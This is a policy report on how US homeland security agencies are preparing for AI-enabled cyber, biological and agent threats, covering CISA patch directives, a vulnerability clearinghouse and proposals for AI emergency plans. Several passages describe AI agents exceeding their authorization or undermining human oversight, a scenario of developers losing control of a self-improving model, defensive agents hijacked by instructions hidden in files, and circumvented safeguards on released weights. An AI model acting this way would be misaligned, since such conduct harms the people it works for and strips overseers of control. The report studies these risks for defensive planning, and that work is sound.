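# Homeland Security Readiness for AI-Enabled Threats: What Public Agencies Should Do Now

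## What homeland security agencies do and which AI threats concern them

Homeland security agencies are the public bodies that prevent, withstand and respond to attacks and disasters inside a country. In the United States the main one is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The two parts of DHS that matter most here are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). CISA defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals, banking and communications, whose failure would harm the whole society. FEMA coordinates disaster preparation, response and recovery. State and local governments do much of the hands-on work.

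Artificial intelligence (AI) concerns these agencies because it can make some attacks easier, cheaper or faster, and because some AI systems now act on computer networks with little supervision. People disagree about which threats agencies should examine, what they should prevent, and which staff, plans and legal powers they should have ready before the systems become more capable.

### The five tasks of preparedness

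US preparedness doctrine goes back to Presidential Policy Directive 8, in which President Barack Obama told the Secretary of Homeland Security to build a national preparedness system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Preparedness*, FEMA took on the job and organised it around five tasks: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery.

FEMA's *National Preparedness Goal* limits "prevention" to stopping threatened or actual terrorism when the threat is imminent. "Protection" covers securing the country against terrorism and disasters in general, and it includes much of what people in the AI debate call prevention. FBI agents who arrest a man for using a chatbot to work out how to make a nerve agent are doing prevention. A government laboratory's test of the chatbot for the same knowledge before its release fits better under protection, as does a CISA order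 to repair software flaws that AI tools can find.

Mitigation reduces the harm from events that prevention does not stop. For example, a water utility might keep hand-operated valves so that an AI-assisted intrusion into its control software does not cut off the water supply. Response covers the period when lives are at stake, such as when hospitals lose their records in an attack and must send patients elsewhere. Recovery restores services, housing and the economy. After an attack on a payments network, it would mean rebuilding account records and getting wages paid.

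As of May 2024, FEMA listed 32 core capabilities under the five tasks, from fire suppression to housing. The list is based on capability-based planning, which chooses preparations by what a government must be able to do across many scenarios, regardless of which is most likely. It covers some AI threats better than others. Cybersecurity has its own entry. The entry on forensics and attribution (tracing an attack to its source) covers only terrorist acts, so it excludes an AI system that breaks into a network with no terrorist behind it. No entry deals with isolating or shutting down a computing service, though a broad one on halting threats might include it.

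FEMA has paired this method with all-hazards planning, which means preparing functions needed in any emergency, such as communications, shelter and command. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, says the all-hazards approach has reached the limit of its usefulness. It promises a National Risk Register and calls for realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The document mentions AI twice, both times as something to build or use, not as a hazard. It is unclear how a threat with little history would fare in such a register.

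Responsibility is also shifting from the federal government to states and localities. Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) declared that states, localities and individuals are the best owners of preparedness. In May 2026 a Trump-appointed council proposed a leaner successor to FEMA, and some disaster experts feared that states and localities could not handle the extra work (CBS News, *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*). In September FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum that essentially redefines emergency management, according to *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026). Today's staff trained on the five tasks, which may no longer be the doctrine in 2027.

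### Four kinds of threat

To break into a network, an intruder has to find a flaw in its software, write code that exploits it, get inside and move around unnoticed. Each step has required scarce skills. An AI system that reads and writes code can do part of this work quickly and against many targets at once. Defenders can use the same ability to search their own software, so the outcome depends a good deal on who gets the tool first and how fast defenders fix flaws. The threat of cyberattacks made AI a priority for the most senior US officials in 2026. On the day Anthropic announced its model Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks. He called the model's capabilities a "step function change", according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices.

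A biological or chemical attack requires knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. AI could supply knowledge, such as how to make an agent or why a batch failed, but it is much less clear that it can make up for missing materials or poor laboratory skill. Analysts therefore ask about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine and a textbook. A model can answer dangerous questions correctly and still give little uplift if the answers were already publicly available. But even a small rise in the odds of a successful attack would matter, because a contagious agent could kill far more people than most network intrusions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have a "Mythos moment" soon, though Horizon adds that many are sceptical.

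AI agents pose a different problem because there may be no attacker. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. It may go beyond what its operators authorized, for example by entering a system that was off limits or copying data without permission. Such an event is called an AI incident if it causes harm or nearly does. If the people responsible cannot readily stop the system, the usual term is loss of control. Police work and deterrence both depend on having a suspect, and here the nearest one may be a company that did not know what its software was doing. Public arrangements for such cases are new. In November 2026, House members of both parties founded a caucus to serve as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are hacked (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November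 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Its main resource is its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services.

Deception and fraud are the most familiar of the four. Criminals use AI tools to clone a relative's voice, forge identity documents or write thousands of plausible messages, and foreign governments can do the same for propaganda. Agencies already respond with the methods they use against other fraud. The FBI collects complaints and publishes warnings about cloned voices. The Treasury's financial crimes office told banks in November 2024 how to recognise deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or video of real people. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that automated calls with AI-made voices need the consent of the person called. These measures don't stop the fraud, and people still lose money to it.

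The debate over preparation nevertheless centres on cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, and unauthorized AI agents. Fraud mostly reaches its victims one at a time, and agencies can adapt to it as they go. An attack on many utilities at once, the release of a pathogen, or an AI agent that nobody can stop could require plans and powers that no agency normally uses. Deception comes up in that debate mainly because it could make any other emergency worse, for example through a forged evacuation order.

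### Who does what in the United States

No single agency is in charge of AI threats. The table lists the main bodies. The AI assignments it gives for CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department are based on Horizon's June 2026 survey, made shortly after President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on AI and security (Federal Register, 2026).

| Body | Ordinary work | Part in AI security |
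|---|---|---|
| CISA (in DHS) | Defends civilian federal networks; advises 16 infrastructure sectors | Issues binding cyber directives to civilian agencies; helps states and operators obtain defensive tools, in some cases frontier models |
| FEMA (in DHS) | Coordinates disaster preparation, response and recovery | Would coordinate relief if an AI-enabled attack caused a disaster |
| Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (in DHS) | Works on detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Reported in 2024 on how AI affects those threats |
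| FBI | Investigates federal crimes and leads on cyber intrusions | Investigates intrusions and terrorist plots, with or without AI |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Gathers signals intelligence; secures classified and military networks | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Treasury | Secures the banking and finance sector | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws; co-leads a voluntary scheme for sharing models before release |
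| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, in Commerce) | Tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers | Examines cyber and biological capabilities; its parent agency has only a consulting role in the June order |
| States and localities | Run police, public health and emergency management | Handle the first hours of most emergencies |
| Private operators | Run much of the power, banking, hospital and communications systems | Repair and, if need be, disconnect their own systems |

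A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Of the entries in the table, the weapons-of-mass-destruction office has the least certain future. Congress created it in 2018 with an expiry date, and in 2025 the administration proposed dissolving it and dividing its work among other parts of the department, so planners should not count on it in its old form.

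DHS has few ways to influence the companies that build AI. CISA's directives bind civilian federal agencies, and its guidance to infrastructure operators is mostly advice. The means of influencing developers belong to other agencies. Agencies can see new models early through the Treasury's scheme or CAISI's agreements, but both are voluntary. The Commerce Department controls exports, and in June 2026 it used that power to restrict foreign access to one frontier model. The Department of War has influence as a customer, and the FBI enforces the laws against computer crime.

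Through CISA, DHS co-leads an important project with the Treasury and the NSA, the classified benchmark that will measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. But CISA's contribution depends on its staff, and the agency lost about a third of its workforce in a year. DHS also has no one among the members Eastern Eye named for the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that Trump announced in October to coordinate federal AI policy.

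DHS therefore works mainly on making targets harder to attack and helping with recovery afterwards. It depends on other agencies and AI companies to learn what the next model will be able to do. Congress could change this. Lau and colleagues describe a proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, to require reporting of AI incidents and let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The proposal would not by itself give DHS that power.

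### How DHS came to the subject

DHS took up AI early, and for years it dealt mostly with its own use of the technology. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (December 2020) set five goals: assess AI's effects on homeland security, invest in AI capabilities, mitigate the risks, develop a workforce and win public trust. The strategy named threats including AI-enabled network intrusions, deepfakes and misinformation campaigns. But it listed countering hostile use of AI last of nine objectives under the goal on risk, after items on data sets, engineering practice and standards. DHS planned to consider updating the strategy in 2024.

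In April 2023 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the department's first AI task force. HSToday's account of the speech again shows a leaning toward using AI, since the task force was to apply it to supply-chain security and to detecting smuggled fentanyl. Mayorkas also promised defence against malicious use of AI and recalled the 9/11 Commission's warning about failures of imagination.

DHS began working more directly with AI developers in April 2024, when it set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its members included heads of leading AI companies, infrastructure executives, public officials and academics. That November, DHS published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that described the safety responsibilities of AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. In January 2025, the incoming administration ended the memberships of DHS's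 advisory committees, including the board's, and the department lost its standing forum with developers.

### A new word and a moving date

Federal documents from late 2026 call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump told agencies to use that term in an order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order's definition, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers the same systems as the existing statutory term "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that term as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people, which would include a spam filter. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field, but the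 order does not use the term that way. A federal plan for "SI risks" is therefore a plan for AI risks, including ordinary ones.

The wording could still gain legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties, but gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress can adopt one. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Trump has also said the securities regulator will soon make the term mandatory, though a binding rule would need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

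Officials who cannot yet agree on what to call the technology can hardly say when it will be mature. Nobody can fix the date implied by calls to act "before advanced AI matures", and recent experience suggests that AI matures one field at a time. In 2020, DHS considered four years a sensible interval before reviewing its strategy. In 2026, the Treasury went from a very limited role in AI policy to a leading one in about six months, largely because of what one model could do in one field. Export controls on AI had centred on chips and the equipment to make them, but within weeks of the June order they extended to a model itself. It is unclear whether biology will be the next field affected.

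The government was still preparing its benchmark for deciding which models are "covered" when Horizon wrote. The benchmark will need constant revision because each release moves the frontier, while the abilities of last year's best models spread to more people. An agency that ties its plans to a particular year will probably prepare too late for some threats and too early for others. It would do better to decide in advance which observed capability or incident should trigger each preparation.

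### Four positions and five questions

Four positions compete over what should come first.

- Advocates of hardening want agencies to repair weak networks and put the best AI tools into defenders' hands before attackers have their equal.
- Advocates of crisis planning want governments to write and rehearse emergency plans made for AI, and to settle beforehand who may order a system isolated or shut down.
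- Advocates of early testing and reporting want officials to examine models before release and hear of incidents quickly, because an agency cannot prepare for abilities it has never seen.
- Advocates of general resilience want the money to go to hospitals, backup systems and local responders that help in any emergency, with firm limits on new powers for security agencies.

They disagree on five questions. How much has AI already added to cyberattacks, and what have AI agents done without authorization? How much does AI add to the threat of biological and chemical attack? Can anyone judge these threats well enough in advance to choose between preparations? Do the agencies have the staff, money and local reach to carry out their advisers' recommendations? Would the plans and legal powers that exist on paper work in a crisis?

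## The case for hardening networks and giving defenders AI first

Advocates of hardening argue that AI is shortening the time software owners have to fix a flaw before someone exploits it. They also expect criminals and hostile governments to have models as good as today's best before long. They therefore want the state to act while defenders have the better tools, by having agencies fix known flaws sooner and giving operators of important systems early access to the best models so they can find the remaining flaws before attackers do.

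Chad Wolf, who was acting Secretary of Homeland Security in Trump's first term, made this case in Townhall in June 2026. Iranian, North Korean and Chinese hackers have used American AI tools for years, he wrote, so Americans should use the same tools to fix their own weaknesses before an attack. He wants qualified infrastructure operators to receive frontier models before the public does. Communications companies would be among the first, because utilities, hospitals, banks and emergency services all run on their networks and one successful attack could stop many services at once.

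The Trump administration shares Wolf's aim but wants to achieve it without compelling companies. Treasury Secretary Bessent defended voluntary cooperation the day after the president's June order, FedScoop reported. In October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued for closer work with industry and against overregulation, according to Starks (2026) in *National cyber director*. The plan therefore needs developers who choose to hold a model back temporarily and operators who can fix the flaws it finds.

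### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Its second section gives agencies cyber-defence tasks with deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

| Task | Who must do it | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cyber defence of military and national security systems first | Secretary of War; Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | Hard to check, since the order asks only for "appropriate and expeditious action" |
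| Issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems | CISA | 2 July | Met: CISA issued a directive on 10 June |
| Expand AI-enabled defensive tools and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get them | CISA | 2 July | Hard to check, since the order sets no number of operators to reach |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | 2 July | Announced on 14 July, already running |
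| Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July | The order requires no public report |
| Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | The order requires no public report |

CISA thus met its most concrete deadline three weeks early. It is less clear whether the Treasury met its deadline for the clearinghouse. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 July, twelve days late, but The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* described the system as already operating that day, so the Treasury may have formed it on time and announced it later.

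The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that CISA should help. Wolf would add water systems, pipelines and telecommunications. But this help may be much less than early access to a frontier model. CISA's duty to make such models available applies only "where appropriate", and a separate, voluntary part of the order, on testing before release, lets officials and developers choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. When Wolf wrote, nobody had decided which companies and sectors those would be.

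The order also provides no new money, so agencies must carry it out with what Congress has already appropriated. The search for grants covers applicants developing tools to detect flaws, which would help a security start-up more than a county hospital that needs someone to install patches.

### How the clearinghouse works

If fifty companies point similar AI models at the same popular program, they will find many of the same flaws, and the program's maintainers will receive fifty overlapping reports. The clearinghouse, which the White House (2026) calls GOLD EAGLE, exists largely to prevent this. The Treasury houses it, CISA and the Department of War support it, and infrastructure companies and open-source software groups take part voluntarily. The order gives it functions that follow the life of a flaw:

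1. Participants scan software for flaws with AI models and other tools. The clearinghouse coordinates them so that they don't all examine the same code.
2. Specialists validate each finding. A model can report a flaw that does not exist, or one that no attacker could reach, and a maintainer who chases false reports has less time for real ones.
3. Staff rank the confirmed flaws. One that lets a stranger take over equipment at hundreds of utilities should come before one that crashes a little-used program.
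4. The software's maintainers write a patch, which is a piece of code that removes the flaw, and test that it breaks nothing else. For open-source software the maintainers may be a few volunteers, so it matters that such groups joined.
5. The clearinghouse coordinates distribution, and operators install the patch.

The last step is also the most dangerous. Once a patch is public, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what the maintainers changed, and work out how to attack anyone who has not yet updated.

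At the launch, the White House said GOLD EAGLE had begun to take in and rank flaws, as CyberScoop also reported. Officials did not say how many flaws had been received, confirmed or repaired, so outsiders cannot tell whether the clearinghouse speeds up repairs. The clearinghouse will also hold a list of serious unfixed flaws, which any foreign intelligence service would like to steal. It cannot make anyone install a patch, though CISA can require civilian federal agencies to do so.

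### The June patching directive

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive dated 10 June, sets how long civilian federal agencies have to repair a flaw. It does not cover military or intelligence systems, and it binds private companies only through federal contracts. According to the security vendor Automox, the older rules allowed 15 days for flaws in systems open to the internet and roughly two weeks for any flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA (2026) said it made the change partly because AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack.

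The new deadline depends on four questions. Can strangers reach the machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can an attacker automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in? Would a successful attacker gain partial or total control? CISA publishes the answers to the last three, so an agency mainly has to know which of its machines are exposed. The table condenses the sixteen combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

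| Status of flaw and machine | Attack not automatable, partial control | Attack not automatable, total control | Attack automatable, partial control | Attack automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalogue, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in catalogue, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalogue, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days plus check |
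| In catalogue, exposed | 14 days | 3 days plus check | 3 days | 3 days plus check |

The "check" is a forensic examination to find out whether an intruder got in before the flaw was patched. CISA recommends a three-day timetable, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Within two hours of a listing, staff decide whether the flaw calls for the check and, if so, set up a way to talk that does not rely on the possibly compromised network. During the first day, they save the contents of the machine's memory, which are lost when the power goes off, and then patch the flaw. They analyse the evidence on the second day and report by the end of the third.

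An agency has 60 days to repair an automatable flaw that gives total control of an internal server, but the limit falls to three days if CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue. This is sensible triage, though the deadline shortens only after attackers have used the flaw against someone. The rule also rewards caution, because an agency can turn a three-day deadline into a 60-day one by taking a machine off the internet.

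IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the deadlines unusually aggressive and shorter than those of most mature companies. The deadlines count calendar days, so a flaw published on a Friday before a holiday may leave staff no working day to fix it. According to the vendor Delinea, CISA estimates that only about 1% of cases fall under the shortest deadline, three days, and that about 60% can wait for an upgrade. The directive also removes some work, because the old rules required staff to treat every catalogue entry as about equally urgent.

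A different complaint is that patching deals with only one way in. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust says the directive ignores accounts and programs that have more access than they need. An intruder who breaks into one unpatched machine can use them to reach the rest of the network. BeyondTrust sells products for managing such access, but the argument holds regardless, because an agency cannot patch everything and should also limit how far an intruder can go.

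Nobody can say yet whether agencies will comply. According to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, agencies had to revise their policies by 7 August, and the new deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. The directive has already led FedRAMP to bring forward similar rules for private cloud providers. FedRAMP had planned to make these rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but moved the date to 7 December 2026. It will revoke the certification of providers that still do not follow the rules after 7 March 2027.

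### A race with dates

Suppose an agency's staff log in from home through a gateway. The gateway's software has a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to take total control of it. Someone finds the flaw on day 0. Attackers have a working exploit on day *x*, and the agency installs the patch on day *y*. The gateway is open to attack for *y* − *x* days, or not at all if the patch comes first.

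In this example, the maintainers take ten days to write the patch, and the agency's deadline runs from its release on day 10. That puts *y* at day 25 at the latest under the old 15-day limit, and day 13 under the new three-day limit. If defenders find the flaw first and keep it quiet, attackers learn of it from the patch. With a good AI model, they might be ready one day later, so *x* would be day 11. If attackers find the flaw first, they might be ready on day 2. The two deadlines are real, but the other figures are illustrative.

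| Who finds the flaw first | Exploit ready (*x*) | Days open under the 15-day limit | Days open under the 3-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Day 11 | 14 | 2 |
| Attackers | Day 2 | 23 | 11 |

Finding the flaw first saves nine days, and the shorter deadline saves twelve. An agency that manages neither is open to attack for 23 days, while one that manages both is open for two. Those two days come from the patch itself, so finding flaws earlier doesn't remove them. To close that gap, the agency has to install the patch within hours, or disconnect the gateway until it can, which would leave nobody able to work from home in the meantime.

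In this example, only the maintainers can do much during the first ten days, so early access to a frontier model helps most when it goes to the companies and volunteers who write widely used software. A hospital that buys the gateway benefits from their work without using the model itself. Wolf's proposal to give operators early access makes the most sense for large operators that write or heavily modify their own software, as many banks and telephone companies do.

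### The allied warning and CISA's plan to 2030

Three weeks after the order, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint call to action. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they say they expect frontier models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. CyberScoop took this to mean that hacking abilities developers now restrict will become broadly available within a year, and noted that the agencies cited no classified sources for their forecast.

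The agencies ask organisations to cut unnecessary outside connections, patch faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access to critical systems, and rehearse their response to a breach. They concede that none of this is new. The advice is worth following even if their forecast turns out wrong, since ordinary criminals exploit the same weaknesses. But repeating advice that organisations have heard for years doesn't give a utility the money to replace a controller that its maker abandoned long ago. The agencies also told leaders to assume that breaches will occur, so even they don't expect hardening to keep every attacker out.

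CISA set out its own priorities on 26 October in a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. "Defend" covers the security of networks, software and industrial equipment. "Harden" focuses on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage, and is meant to get intelligence to operators faster. "Prevail" covers emergency communications, exercises and the advisers in CISA's ten regional offices. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that Acting Director Nick Andersen described a move from passive defence to removing intruders' footholds before they can use them. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries* adds that the agency will lead national analysis of how to secure new technologies, including AI.

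The strategy's timetable is slower than its urgent language suggests. CISA is to begin reviewing its services within 60 days, by Christmas 2026. A plan with measures of success is due within 180 days, in April 2027, and a progress report within a year. If the Five Eyes agencies' timeline of "months" is right, AI models will have changed considerably before CISA decides how to measure its own work.

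According to MeriTalk, CISA also intends to give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and to concentrate on the most consequential systems. An agency with limited staff has to choose, and this choice follows the White House's turn away from all-hazards planning in June. But it relies on CISA being able to tell in advance which failures would be worst. For example, a small water utility may rank low on a national list even though it is a town's only supply.

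### The December warning on encryption

On 2 December 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA disclosed in a joint statement that US AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies were warning of a weakness in the mathematics that keeps data secret, rather than the software mistakes that patches repair. After assessing the matter with the companies, they concluded that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They still urged faster upgrades because they expect criminals and hostile states to have similar AI models too.

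The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies did not say which encryption is affected, what technical steps operators must take, or by when. The agencies' statement extends Executive Order 14412, which Trump signed in June, on the transition to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist both future quantum computers and ordinary ones). The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes the government's plan to bring AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and infrastructure operators together for the work. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the move the same day.

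The NSA sounded more alarmed in a separate notice that day. It called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor any they could not upgrade immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly, according to Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

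The two messages are compatible, because encrypted data can be stolen long before anyone can read it. Intelligence services already copy such data and store it until they can decrypt it. A hospital that upgrades its encryption in 2027 protects the records it sends from then on, but not those a thief copied in 2026. Waiting for proof that a code has been broken would therefore be too late to protect the data already stolen.

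The replacement may not be permanent either. Days before the warning, Anthropic released theoretical work, done with unreleased models, on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. According to the company's account, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the new method has no practical effect at the key sizes in real use. Anthropic still counts both standards among the strongest available, but the result lowers its long-term confidence in the structure they rely on. An operator about to spend heavily on new encryption should therefore buy systems that let it switch algorithms without replacing the equipment.

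### Objections and replies

Operators cannot update much of their most important equipment by CISA's deadlines. The controllers that run pumps, turbines and chemical processes may stay in service for decades, and engineers often have to stop the plant to update them. If the gateway in the example were such a controller, the update might have to wait for the next planned shutdown, say on day 190. If attackers could reach the controller, it would be open to attack for 179 days when defenders found the flaw first and 188 days when attackers did, so early access to a frontier model would shorten the exposure by only nine days.

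Advocates reply that attackers should not be able to reach the controller at all. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating systems that don't need an outside connection, and CISA's strategy would help operators identify their industrial devices and detect odd behaviour on them. In May, CISA also began CI Fortify, an initiative with guidance on how to keep operating during a cyberattack. This is a good reply, but it shifts the plan towards isolation and manual operation, which protect this equipment more than faster patching or better AI. Many utilities rely on remote connections for maintenance, and CISA can only recommend that private owners give those up.

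If three-day deadlines strain large companies with full security teams, a small operator such as a rural hospital with one or two technicians will not keep up with a model that finds hundreds of flaws. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that AI will not help defenders automatically, and that governments, companies and non-profit groups must work to spread the tools and make them usable. Advocates can answer that the hospital need not run a model itself, because software makers can fix flaws before they sell a product, cloud providers can patch thousands of customers at once, and the clearinghouse can send a short ranked list instead of a long raw one.

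That answer is persuasive where a vendor still maintains the software. It doesn't help with the old, unsupported systems on the Five Eyes list, which somebody has to pay to replace. Small operators would also need someone to call, most naturally at CISA. But CISA has fewer staff than before and, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, no place on the White House's new AI task force. If the administration gives CISA the job of reaching thousands of small operators, excluding the agency from AI policy coordination will make that job harder.

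Defensive AI can itself become a target. An agent that searches a network for flaws must read code and log in to machines, and one that installs patches must be able to change them. Whoever takes control of the agent gains the same access. An attacker may not need a password, because some agents follow instructions hidden in files or web pages they read. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that agents able to find unknown flaws benefit society when used responsibly but pose significant risks when used maliciously. Giving more organisations early access also creates more places from which a model or its findings could leak.

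Operators can reduce this danger by giving an agent only the access its task requires, letting it work on a copy of the system, and having a person approve each change. The executive order requires protections against leaks and disloyal insiders when the government receives an unreleased model, but it lists none for the trusted partners. Officials should add them before extending early access to hundreds of operators. Most small operators would be safer with a tested patch than with the model that found the flaw.

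The broadest objection is that the plan deals with cyberattacks and little else. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order concentrates on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and continues a shift from making AI systems behave as people intend to protecting those systems and the country from attack. The order's cyber-defence section would not help a health department notice an unusual outbreak. The order's criminal provisions cover people who use AI agents to break into computers, but not agents that break in unprompted.

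Advocates can fairly reply that the government should start where the danger is visible and the remedies are known. Hardening also helps against AI agents that exceed their instructions, since they need an unpatched machine or an overly broad permission just as a human intruder does. A hospital whose records stay available copes better with any disaster, including an epidemic. But hardening networks does not stop a pathogen or settle who may order an AI service shut down. It can reasonably come first in an agency whose main job is cyber defence. The case for putting it first is weaker for DHS as a whole, which also has to prepare for attacks that don't involve computer networks.

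## The case for emergency plans made for AI crises

Advocates of crisis planning expect some AI emergencies to unfold within hours and to fit no existing plan. They want the government to decide in advance who would notice such an emergency, who would take charge and who could act, because officials will lose time they need if they have to argue about this during a crisis. Researchers at the think tanks RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) have made much of this case.

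The government already has plans for cyberattacks, and many AI emergencies would look like cyberattacks at first. But those plans treat a computer system as the victim. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the main federal guide to handling cyber incidents, and it uses the same working definition of an incident as CISA's playbook. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that this definition fits AI as a victim or target. If an AI agent leaves a test and enters someone else's network, the AI is the intruder instead.

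In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* introduced the official term "SI control incident" for cases in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, and so compromise either the limits their operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for companies that train and test such agents, so the agencies that would have to respond still need a plan of their own.

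### Three scenarios from 2024

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) made an early case for AI emergency plans in *AI Emergency Preparedness* by working through three imagined emergencies and asking what federal officials would know and could do in each.

In the first, a company uses its newest model to automate much of its own research, and progress speeds up tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses, fearing that a less careful competitor will get there first. In time, the staff no longer understand the experiments and lose control of the system. Some employees would have warned the government had they known whom to contact.

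In the second scenario, a developer pauses work on a dangerous model, and a foreign government steals its weights, probably with an insider's help. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and enough computers can run it. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights after adding safeguards to stop it from answering questions about biological weapons. Within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.

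Wasil and colleagues chose these scenarios because they were plausible, and conceded that the particular takeover story in the first was quite unlikely. They were more interested in where the government's response would break down, and they found weaknesses at three points:

- **Detection.** An executive order of 2023 made developers report the results of safety tests. A developer who noticed a worrying ability during ordinary work did not have to report it.
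- **Escalation.** A junior official who received a warning might not know where to send it. A senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem.
- **Response.** Officials had only begun to think about such cases, and they would have few options left once a model's weights were stolen or published.

The last finding complicates the case for emergency plans. In two of the three scenarios, the paper focuses almost entirely on prevention because little would work afterwards. Emergency planning is most useful for the first scenario, where the government could still step in. The paper recommends that the government halt the system's development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours.

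Several of the ten proposals would help officials learn of trouble sooner, such as regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by trained people, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. An emergency preparedness office would write plans with set triggers, flowcharts, and contact details for people at AI companies and computing providers, and regular drills would test them. Other proposals include better briefings for officials, stronger protection for model weights, a clearer division of work among agencies, and ways to reach other governments quickly.

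### What the government has done since

The first change was the loss of the reporting rules, which ended when Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. That July, his AI Action Plan called for the government to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted that passage in *AI Incident Management* at the opening of a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants.

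In November, NIST published the workshop report, which warned that traditional ways of organising a response "may fracture" when applied to AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide, with one part on cyber incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, the government had described the problem well but had not finished rewriting the guide.

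The October practices went further by asking companies to score the severity of incidents, hold drills, use outside auditors and notify the government. They also direct developers' voluntary reports to the NSA and to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This partly addresses the complaint that nobody knew whom to contact.

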